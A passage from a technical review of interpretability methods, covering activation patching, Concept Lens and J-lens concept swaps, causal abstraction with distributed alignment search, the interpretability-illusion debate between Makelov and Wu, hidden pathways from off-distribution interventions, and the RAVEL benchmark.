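Busigin and Pinter patched activations from successful splits into failed ones to find the components responsible. For pairs that shared the second fragment, like "po|or" and "err|or", copying the attention output of the model's second layer at "or" moved the final vector towards "poor" and closed 53 per cent of the gap between the two runs. For pairs that shared the first fragment, like "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the same patch closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the MLP output closed 53 per cent. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP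 combines it with the current one. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested, spread over one to ten layers.

The first of these patches pushed the model towards "poor", but the vectors written by the attention heads with the largest effect had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the embedding of the whole word. The patch seems to have inserted something like "the previous fragment was 'po'", and later components used that to produce the word. So when a patch makes a model produce a new word, the patched-in vectors may not represent that word.

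The study covers only words that also exist as single tokens, because the single-token version was the standard for success. The two versions of each word are spelled the same, so the rebuilt vector may represent the written word rather than its meaning.

### Why a vector for "black" is not enough

No single token means "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked the token "black" eighth. But the vector for "black" is the same whether the text is about black holes or black coffee, so reading out or swapping along that vector cannot distinguish the two. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" does not solve this, because the sum would be the same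 for "hole black".

The paper's own method, Concept Lens, gives each complete concept its own vector:

1. Propose candidates. The researchers take promising first tokens from the J-lens ranking, such as "black", and have the model complete each one into a concept with the original prompt in view.
2. Derive a vector. They put each candidate into a carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. They record the activations at chosen positions in the sentence about Paris.
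3. Score the candidates. They compare each vector with the activation under study and rank the concepts alongside ordinary tokens.

The derived vector for a concept C is

v_C = Σ α_t · (h(t; C) − μ_t)

where h(t; C) is the activation at position t of the sentence about Paris, μ_t is the usual activation at that position, and the weights α_t add up to 1. The sentence is the same for every candidate, so differences between the vectors must come from the concept named earlier. The researchers chose the weights using 300 single-token words, so that the derived vectors agreed with the J-lens vectors for those words.

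A vector derived at one layer may not suit another. To move it, they look for the vector v that minimises

|J_s · v − J_c · v_C|² + λ|v|²

Here J_c and J_s are the average Jacobians at the carrier layer and the layer under study, and λ sets the penalty on long vectors. The new vector has about the same average effect on the final layer as the original.

The proposal step limits what the method can find. Starting from the J-lens, this step proposed the right concept for 30.1 to 56.4 per cent of the test prompts, depending on the model. A model that can read the prompt might also solve the riddle from the text alone. To test for this, the researchers took pairs of prompts for which the method had proposed both concepts, and scored the same two candidates against each prompt's activation. The right concept scored higher for 92.7 to 99.2 per cent of prompts, so the activation contained information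 that distinguished the two concepts.

They checked the derivation step with 500 other words that are single tokens in all five models. They split each word into fragments, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a vector from them. Of the 500 words' J-lens vectors, the closest to the derived vector was the whole word's own in at least 98 per cent of cases. Using the first fragment's vector, or the average of both fragments' vectors, gave a match in at most 66.8 per cent.

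Concepts that share a first token, such as black hole and black coffee, were harder to distinguish. The test used 37 such pairs and counted a pair as a success only if each prompt favoured its own concept. Concept Lens succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model, while the first token's vector cannot separate any of them. The derived vectors therefore contain information about the whole phrase, but often not enough to distinguish it from another phrase that starts with the same token.

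### 2,400 swaps in each of five models

For the causal test, the researchers used 1,200 pairs of prompts that GPT-5.5 wrote from concepts, relations and answers they supplied. The prompts in a pair use the same relation but imply different concepts and have different answers. Swapping in both directions gives 2,400 trials per model. Each concept takes two to four tokens. About 37 per cent are single words that the tokenizer splits, such as "blackmail", and the rest are phrases.

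The full swap removes the original concept C and adds the partner concept D at a fixed set of layers:

h ← h − (h · v_C) v_C + β · v_D

Both vectors have length one. The removal applies to the last 12 positions of the prompt, and the addition applies to the last n positions, where n is the number of tokens in D. The strength β is the size of the partner prompt's activation along v_D, so the researchers did not tune it to get the answer they wanted.

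They measured how often the partner's answer entered the model's ten most likely answers, and how often the original answer stayed there. In a clean swap, the partner's answer is in the top ten and the original is not. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter standard, which required the intended answer to come first.

Three further versions of the experiment separate the parts of the swap. One only adds the partner concept, one only deletes the original, and one adds a random direction at the matched strength without deleting anything. The results below, in percentages of trials, are for vectors based on the J-lens:

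| Model | Partner's answer in top ten, full swap | Clean, full swap | Clean, add only | Clean, delete only | Clean, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5 | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.0 | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6 | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.6 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.2 | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Adding the partner concept is the main reason the partner's answer rises. Addition alone brought that answer into the top ten in 20.1 to 58.0 per cent of trials, against 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for a random direction. Deletion mainly suppresses the original answer. After deletion alone, the original answer stayed in the top ten in only 30.0 to 43.2 per cent of trials, while the partner's answer appeared there in about 5 per cent or fewer.

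The random direction is a fair comparison for the addition but not for the deletion. Removing an equally large random component might also have pushed the original answer down, and none of the versions included that control. Failures are also hard to interpret, since a model may answer some of these prompts without representing the intended concept.

The effect of swapping a J-lens vector may always depend on the one token it belongs to, but no token corresponds to "black hole". A vector that leads to facts about black holes has to carry information from the combination, because "black" also fits coffee and "hole" also fits golf. A successful swap of this kind therefore counts against the idea that these interventions work only on items in the vocabulary, which a single-token swap cannot do.

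The carrier prompt names the concept in English, so the vector might represent that phrase rather than the concept. An experimenter could test this by deriving one vector from "black hole" and another from "trou noir" or a description, then checking whether they have the same effect.

The vector may also contain the answer. When a model has just read "black hole" and an instruction to remember it, its activations may already include associated words such as "event horizon". A swap would then insert the answer along with the concept. Applying the same vector to several questions about black holes would help show whether a swap changes the concept itself, as would swapping concepts that share a first token. The test on the 37 pairs measured only how such concepts ranked, not the effect of swapping them.

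### A neuron that adds "John"

The reverse problem arises when one token serves several concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

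Two people, or a person and a program, can share a name without sharing anything else. To decide whether the neuron writes the name or a concept, it helps to look at how much its output can vary. An MLP neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain:

h ← h + a · w

Only the number a depends on the prompt. A neuron could write opposite directions if a changed sign between prompts, but this one contributes only when a is negative, so it adds the same direction, −w, for the program and for the evangelist. From this contribution, later layers could distinguish the two Johns only by its strength, so the name better describes what the neuron writes.

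The J-lens readout alone would not settle this. Shone and Dunlap use the lens to interpret what neurons write, but it has no entry for "John the Ripper", so it might show "John" even for a vector that stood for the program specifically. The argument from the fixed vector does not depend on which label the lens gives.

A name can still contribute to a computation about a particular person. The context that activated the neuron remains in the residual stream, and later layers could combine it with "John", much as an MLP combines "po" with "or". The information about which John is meant would then come from that context rather than from the neuron.

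An experimenter who studied only the Gospel could easily mistake this neuron for a representation of the evangelist. Switching it off might make the model worse at naming the Gospel's author, however the question was worded, yet the neuron would be just as involved in a question about passwords. A test of the third premise therefore needs prompts that use the same word with a different meaning, as well as prompts that express the same meaning with a different word.

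French could provide a further test, because the Gospel's author is "Jean" in French but the program keeps its English name. A neuron that writes the string "John" should help with the French answer only for the program. If the neuron also made "Jean" more likely, it would be writing a name independent of language, though still not a concept of either John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. The John neuron is consistent with this if it adds one thing, the name, for two unrelated reasons. Other cases are less clear. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. Both words end in "-ado", which suggests a link through spelling, but the link could also be one of meaning, because Colorado has tornadoes.

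### Patching one sense of a word into another

With an ambiguous word, researchers can keep the token fixed and change only its meaning in context. If patching the activations at "bank" from one sentence into another changes the model's predictions, the token cannot explain the change, because it is the same in both sentences.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word. Some of these words have unrelated meanings, like "bank", and others have meanings that have drifted apart, like "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. At each layer, the researchers copied the residual stream at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other, then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next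 tokens matched those for the source sentence.

For words with unrelated meanings, the average overlap was 23 to 34 per cent after patches in early layers. It rose to between 66 and 79 per cent in middle layers and to at least 95 per cent in late ones. Words with related meanings followed almost the same pattern.

The high overlap in late layers is less impressive than it looks. We would expect it if the researchers read the prediction at the patched position. Near the end of the model, the vector there almost determines the next token, so copying it nearly copies the output. Results from the middle layers are more informative because much of the computation happens after the patch.

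Even there, the patch may have transferred more than the word's sense, since the vector at "bank" also contains other information from the preceding text. To isolate the sense, an experimenter could ask a later question that depends on it, such as whether this kind of bank lends money.

A sentence pair is also informative only if the clue comes before the ambiguous word. One of the example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models process text from left to right, so the vector at "bank" is identical in both sentences, and patching it should have no effect.

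Scott and colleagues also found that similar vectors can lead a model to different words, so vector similarity is a poor guide to whether the model distinguishes two senses. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between two unrelated senses of a word rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in middle layers. It then fell to 0.42 in late layers, even though the predictions read from the vectors differed most there.

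The J-lens has only one vector for "bank", so it cannot separate the word's senses. If a swap with that vector produced answers about lending, that sense might have come from the prompt. Testing the same vector in prompts about rivers would show how much of the meaning comes from the vector.

### Tokens that seem to name an operation

Some tokens in a readout seem to describe what the model is doing, rather than a thing in the text or an answer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda reports preliminary evidence of these "interpretative meta-tokens" in Qwen 3.6 27B. When the model reads ambiguous text, the J-lens shows Chinese tokens such as 什么意思 ("what does this mean"), even when the text is entirely in English. The model seems to be working out how to interpret the sentence.

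Nanda's group tested this by steering the model away from the vectors for these tokens. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explains the pun on "beat". After steering, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. In another example, the model normally continues a poem in rhyme, but it stopped rhyming after steering. Random vectors had little or no effect, even though the researchers also searched for the highest steering strength that kept the output coherent for those vectors.

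The loss of rhyme is useful evidence because the normal continuation does not discuss the poem's meaning. If steering only stopped the model from writing phrases like "this means", the continuation should still have rhymed.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the vector represents the operation its token names. Subtracting only the activation's component along the vector generally had no effect, and only stronger steering changed the response. The group attributes this to the J-lens vector only approximating the direction the model uses, so removing it leaves part of the content behind. But strong steering could also have changed the response by disturbing related processing that the token does not name.

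The token may also appear for a simpler reason. People who post a puzzling sentence online often ask what it means, so the model may have learned to expect that question after ambiguous text. The tokens largely disappeared when the researchers introduced a poem with the words "A poem:", but this fits both explanations, because a clear label removes the need to work out the context and also makes the question less likely to follow.

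A token can name an operation without its vector controlling that operation. When Qwen finds the lowest common multiple of two numbers, the lens shows "gcd", for greatest common divisor. One way to find the multiple is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor, which for 27 and 90 gives 2,430 / 9 = 270. Changing the activation along the "gcd" vector did not affect the answer in the expected way. The researchers then built separate vectors for the divisor's value by averaging activations from many problems. Using these to replace 9 with 3 could change the answer to 810, which is 2,430 / 3, so the model does seem to use this calculation.

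The group searched for more tokens of this kind and found fewer than they had hoped. They suspect the vocabulary is the reason, because the J-lens can show an operation only if a single token names it. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, which may be why the clearest examples are Chinese. Concept Lens can read out longer descriptions. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked "humour or irony" third when the context made a phrase sarcastic and 4,930th when the context made the same phrase sincere. The comparison involved no intervention, so it shows that the activation reflected the difference in meaning, but not that the model used the activation to interpret the phrase.

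## Whether the swap acts on a variable the model already uses

When researchers replaced the greatest common divisor inside Qwen, its answer could change to match, so the later layers were evidently able to calculate with the inserted number. The fourth premise also requires that the model was already calculating with the part that the swap replaced, because otherwise the researchers may have created a new mechanism. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a large system carries out a simpler calculation, gives a formal way to test this.

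### Adding three numbers

The Stanford AI Lab explains the theory with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the right total. The correct totals don't show how the network reaches them. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers and then the third, which we can write as a small program:

S = a + b

output = S + c

Suppose the experimenter suspects that a group of neurons, L, holds the partial sum S. An interchange intervention tests this by patching L from one run into another and comparing the result with the same replacement in the program. Take 1, 3, 5 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source input. In the program, S is 4 for the base and 9 for the source. Inserting the source's S into the base calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14, so the network should also output 14 when the experimenter copies L from the source run. Other contents of L would mostly give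 other outputs:

| Content of L | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 9 |
| c | 10 |
| b | 11 |
| a | 12 |
| b + c | 12 |
| a + b | 14 |
| a and b, stored separately | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 |

This swap cannot distinguish a from b + c, though swaps between other inputs could. But no choice of inputs can distinguish a network that stores a + b from one that stores a and b side by side, because copying both numbers always copies their sum too.

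Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the general definition. Let τ be a map that translates states of the network into states of the program. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i,

τ(network on x, after i) = program on τ(x), after τ(i)

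If a network matches a program exactly, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the program. Real networks rarely match this well, so researchers use a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy. It is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap equals the program's answer after the corresponding swap. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect on the network and the program. Experimenters test only a sample of interventions, and guessing can score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no task.

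The measure is stricter than ordinary accuracy, since a network can answer every question correctly without using the program's method. The two-hop tests on Claude measured something similar for a program that first finds an intermediate result and then looks up a fact about it. But those swaps inserted a general vector for a token, while an interchange intervention copies what the model computed on another input.

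### Learning which part to swap

A variable may not correspond to any group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units contain a rotated copy of the inputs:

H1 = 0.94 · x1 − 0.34 · x2

H2 = 0.34 · x1 + 0.94 · x2

The network outputs "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), a program that stores the two inputs separately outputs "true" once the first input comes from the source. But copying H1 from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If we rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are x1 and x2. Swapping the first of these gives (1, 1), and the network outputs "true". The network did store the inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with its units.

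Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically:

1. The experimenter writes the program, chooses a layer and position in the network, and decides how many dimensions, k, the variable should occupy.
2. A rotation matrix R transforms the base and source activations. The first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the inverse rotation turns the result back into an ordinary activation.
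3. The network continues from this activation. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's answers match the program's, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
4. The experimenter measures interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that it also learns k, using a mask that sets how much of each coordinate to copy.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and decides whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). They found directions for both equalities with 100 per cent accuracy, so the network appears to work out both equalities before comparing them.

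The method's weakness is that its training rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer. J-lens vectors come from a general average rather than a search for successful swaps, so they are less likely to reflect quirks of the network that happen to make a swap work.

### A direction that works without having been used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a direction can pass such a test even though the model never used it. The trick needs only two dimensions. Suppose that one component of a model has these activations:

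h(France) = (−2, 0) and h(China) = (2, 0)

The first coordinate differs between the countries, but no later layer responds to it. The second is always 0, but later layers would produce "Beijing" if it rose to 2. The experimenter swaps along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). For a single direction of length one, DAS adds the difference between the two projections:

h(patched) = h(France) + (v · h(China) − v · h(France)) · v

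= (−2, 0) + 2.83 · (0.71, 0.71)

= (0, 2)

The model now answers "Beijing". The first coordinate supplied the difference between the countries, and swapping along the diagonal put half of that difference into the second coordinate, where it changed the answer. Swapping only the first coordinate changes nothing that later layers respond to, and swapping only the second replaces 0 with 0. Copying the whole activation gives (2, 0) and the answer remains "Paris", so the partial swap has an effect that the full swap does not.

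Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. Many such combinations are possible in the hidden neurons of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on later computation.

They looked for the illusion in sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, so that the model should continue with the other. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. Earlier research had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained DAS to find a direction for the name's position in that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that introduced the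 names in opposite orders:

| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

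The middle column gives the average percentage drop in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. When the drop is above 100 per cent, the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

The MLP results follow the pattern of the two-dimensional example. Swapping the activation along one direction nearly halves the model's preference, but swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens it. Most of the one-direction effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depends on the disconnected part, but "disconnected" has a looser meaning there because every direction was relevant to some later component. Makelov and colleagues counted a residual-stream direction as disconnected if it did not affect where the three main name-copying heads attended.

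Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall. A swap along one MLP direction could make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but not after they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This could explain why a popular method for editing facts succeeds even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The method makes a small change to one weight matrix, which they show is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction.

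### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that there is nothing illusory about a direction with a disconnected part. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and not all of this variation has to affect the next layer, so a faithful direction may include some that doesn't.

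Wu and colleagues make the point with a network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. Only the third value carries x to the output. Swapping it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output to 5. When they swap only the part of this direction that affects the output, they get 1.8, so the test for illusions would reject the third value even though it is the correct answer.

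But the 1.8 depends on the vector's length. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than one, and a swap along a direction needs a vector of length one. After rescaling, the swap gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The illusory direction also keeps its full effect, because the network has a single output, so the connected parts of any two directions differ only in length. The test therefore can't separate a faithful direction from an illusory one in a network this simple. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden values exchanges the roles of the two directions.

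The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions, in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of such sentences right. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find a variable, not as a misleading success. When they repeated the search, interchange accuracy was 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream, so this measure was already enough to find the right location. They also criticise the use of logit differences, because the model's preference for the right name can halve without changing the prediction, as when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction could simply learn to return the source's answer. That would be possible in any model that gives answers.

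Makelov and colleagues anticipated part of this. When several components contribute to an answer, a component that shifts half of the preference matters, because three such components would reliably change the answer. They also tested the name direction on new names and sentence templates, which showed that it was not just fitted to its training examples.

Their strongest evidence comes from a further control, in which they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and could still find a direction among its hidden neurons, with an even larger effect. Training cannot have built a variable for the name's position into random weights. The MLP can be redescribed as containing two pathways for the position that normally cancel, with the swap disturbing one of them. Wu and colleagues find such cases interesting as hidden causal structure. But if random weights also contain such pathways, finding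 them is little evidence of what the model learned.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a partial swap can shift an answer along a route that the model does not normally use. Wu and colleagues showed that the known cases have small effects on predictions or come from training on a single pair, and that a disconnected part is not in itself a sign of error. Both groups found the same variable in the residual stream. An experimenter can easily check for the problem by swapping the component's whole activation. If that has no effect but swapping one direction within it does, the direction probably wasn't carrying the signal.

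J-lens swaps should be less prone to this illusion because each J-lens vector is an average gradient of a token's score. If changing the activation in some direction never affected the final layer, the gradient would have no component along that direction, so the vector would have no disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction from a gradient, and it kept nearly all of its effect in the same test. However, this argument rules out only directions that never affect the final layer. A direction could affect it on other texts, and so contribute to the average, yet have no effect on the prompt under study.

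### States the model does not reach by itself

An intervention can also act on a variable the model already uses but give the model a combination of values that no prompt produces, even if each value is normal on its own. Suppose that all natural activations for a class lie within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that making every possible swap of this sort produces some activations outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. The paper also measured such departures for three common methods, including DAS.

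Some departures do no harm, for example when later layers ignore the unusual part. Others activate what the paper calls hidden pathways. In its worked example, a layer receives four values and has three units, each of which is active only when its input is positive. The network answers "A" if any unit is active. Its natural inputs are:

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

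The first two units respond to the two examples of class A. The third computes x1 + x2 − x3 − x4, which is never positive on these inputs. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first example of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". The first two units are inactive, and the answer comes entirely from the third, which no natural example of A activates. Yet an experimenter would conclude that the added vector represents class A. Adding the same vector to the second example of class B activates the first unit, as a natural example of A would. The network answers "A" in both cases, so the answer doesn't show which units produced it.

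A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the same intervention produces "A" in some contexts and an unrelated class "C" in others that would not normally lead to "C". An experimenter who tested only the first set of contexts would miss the problem.

J-lens swaps at double strength succeeded more often than normal ones, but they can push activations past the values that natural prompts produce. Some of the extra successes may come from changing a variable the model already uses, which a normal swap changed too little, while others may depend on a pathway that no natural prompt uses. Comparing the swapped activations with those from prompts about ants would help distinguish these cases.

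The paper's remedy adds a second goal to DAS training. It penalises the distance between the swapped activation and the average of natural activations that have the values the swap is meant to produce. After a swap from France to China in a question about capitals, for instance, the activation should resemble those from ordinary questions about China's capital. In a simulation, training on this goal alone reduced a measure of the distance between natural and swapped activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 per cent in both cases. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

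In the simulation, directions that kept activations closer to natural ones also transferred better to classes outside the training set. But the paper acknowledges that staying close to natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely and does not rule them out. It recommends that experimenters report how far their interventions depart from natural activations, and repeat the interventions in varied contexts.

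### Whether J-lens vectors behave like features

Even a modest swap might act along a direction with no special role in the model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) developed a test for whether a direction has such a role in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. Researchers commonly assume that a language model represents more features (meaningful directions) than its activations have dimensions. If so, the features must overlap, and each adds a little noise to others. In theory, a model that computes with overlapping features has to suppress this noise without suppressing the features. It should therefore react more strongly to a change along a single feature than to an equally large change spread over several.

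They rotate an activation gradually towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measure how much a late layer changes. Small rotations have little effect, but beyond some angle the response rises. They then repeat this for mixtures of two directions. If x and y are the amounts of change along the two, and the model is equally sensitive to both, the response depends on

|x|^p + |y|^p

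When p is 2, only the total size of the change matters, not its direction. When p is greater than 2, an even mixture must be larger than a change along one direction to produce the same response. The ratio is 2^(1/2 − 1/p), so the mixture must be about 5 per cent larger at p = 2.3.

Their candidate features included differences in average activations between two sets of sentences, such as sentences like "He ran home" and sentences like "She ran home". For these, p was about 2.3 across six models. It was close to 2 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired texts. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

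At Neel Nanda's suggestion, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied their test to J-lens vectors in Qwen3.6-27B, at layer 36 of 64. The test needs pairs of directions that are nearly at right angles, so they used 100 pairs of vectors for Chinese words. They also tried English words, but so few pairs met this condition that they had to relax it. Ferreira da Silva reports that the J-lens vectors do not seem to be aligned with the model's features, while the differences between average activations in the same model had p above 2. Both became less confident in the J-lens as a result, but also in their own test, because the lens performs well in other respects.

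The two results may be compatible. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* finds that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer in a similar way across contexts. A blend of several features could have this property without being a feature itself. Judging by the toy model, such a blend would have p close to 2, even if it lay fairly near a true feature. This would fit Nanda's view that a J-lens vector approximates a concept's direction, with errors. A swap would then change the variable the model uses, but also disturb nearby ones.

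*in search of natural features* argues that a direction the model actively corrects is important to the model's own computation, whereas other methods may only find patterns in the data. If so, failing the error-correction test weakens the case that J-lens swaps act on the model's own variables. But the theory does not establish that every variable must be protected this way. The result also may not apply to Claude, because the test was run on Qwen, where Nanda's team could not replicate the rhyme and arithmetic swaps.

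### Matching any algorithm to any network

So far, each swap has used a direction or a set of directions, which assumes that the model stores a variable linearly. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and the map between network and program could be far more complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, the test becomes almost empty. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

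- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows why this is possible. Suppose it adds b and c first and never computes a + b. Since every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can still assign the right value of a + b to each activation. When the experimenter changes this value from 4 to 9, the map can return an activation that makes the network output 14. The swap succeeds on every input, even though the map, not the network, computes a + b. Language models plausibly meet the conditions, at least approximately. Sutter and colleagues also prove that newly initialised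 transformers almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding.

They tested how easily such maps can be learned, first on the task of comparing two equalities. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell in the third layer of a small network, as in the original experiments with DAS. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the map. The most complex map still achieved over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

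They then tested the task with two names on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The program recorded the order of the names and used it to choose the answer. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the program with all four models, and reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size, although untrained models do not satisfy the theorem's fifth condition. The largest model began to show some ability to solve the task around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect accuracy from the start. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

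A perfect score therefore means little unless we also know how much of the task the map could compute by itself. One option is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the trick with the adding network, but it assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which the experiment may have been meant to establish. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there are independent reasons to accept that assumption. They add that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task.

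The other answer is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, which may amount to a giant lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. It had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the test set must differ from the training set in the relevant respect, which here is the names. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network as a control.

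J-lens swaps largely avoid this problem. They are linear, and their vectors come from unrelated texts, without any training on the answers the swap should produce. The experimenter can still choose the layers and strength, but these choices give far less freedom than an eight-layer network does.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A swap might act on a variable the model already uses and still change more than its label implies. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this problem. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and each item has several attributes. For the 3,552 cities, these are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

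Suppose that a method claims to have found the part of an activation that holds a city's continent. The experimenter copies this part from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of", and the model should now answer "Asia". The same swap into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The benchmark scores both requirements:

- Cause = the share of swaps that give the target attribute its new value
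- Isolate = the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes
- Disentangle = (Cause + Isolate) / 2

Both requirements are necessary because each is easy to meet alone. Copying everything about Tokyo could score 1 for Cause but 0 for Isolate, so Cause alone would not distinguish a wholesale replacement from a precise one. Doing nothing scores 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolate. Both give a Disentangle score of 0.5.

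Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of DAS trained on both requirements at once scored best. They tested it on cities or prompts not used in training. Perfect scores may be impossible, since a model need not store the attributes separately, and some attributes depend on others. If a swap changes Paris's country to Japan, for instance, its continent should change too.

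The France-to-China swap, which changed the capital, the language and the continent together, would do badly on Isolate for any one of these attributes. This doesn't count against it as a swap of countries, because all three follow from the country. But it should leave other facts unchanged. In a prompt about a French doctor and a German lawyer, it should change the doctor's country but not the lawyer's country or either person's profession.

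Success on new cities shows that the subspace for continents doesn't depend on a list of city names from training. But the subspace could hold the word "Asia" for output instead of the continent. A question whose answer depends on the continent without naming it would help distinguish the two, such as whether the city's continent is larger than Africa. If the subspace holds the continent, replacing Europe with Asia should change the answer from no to yes.

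### Genuine variables that stand for words

Most of these tests separate variables that a model uses from ones that an experimenter has created, but not concepts from tokens, because a token's identity is also a variable that the model uses. Geiger and colleagues found a clear case of this with DAS. They fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word, as a sentence about a dog might entail the same sentence about a mammal. DAS found a part of the activation that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100 per cent interchange accuracy.

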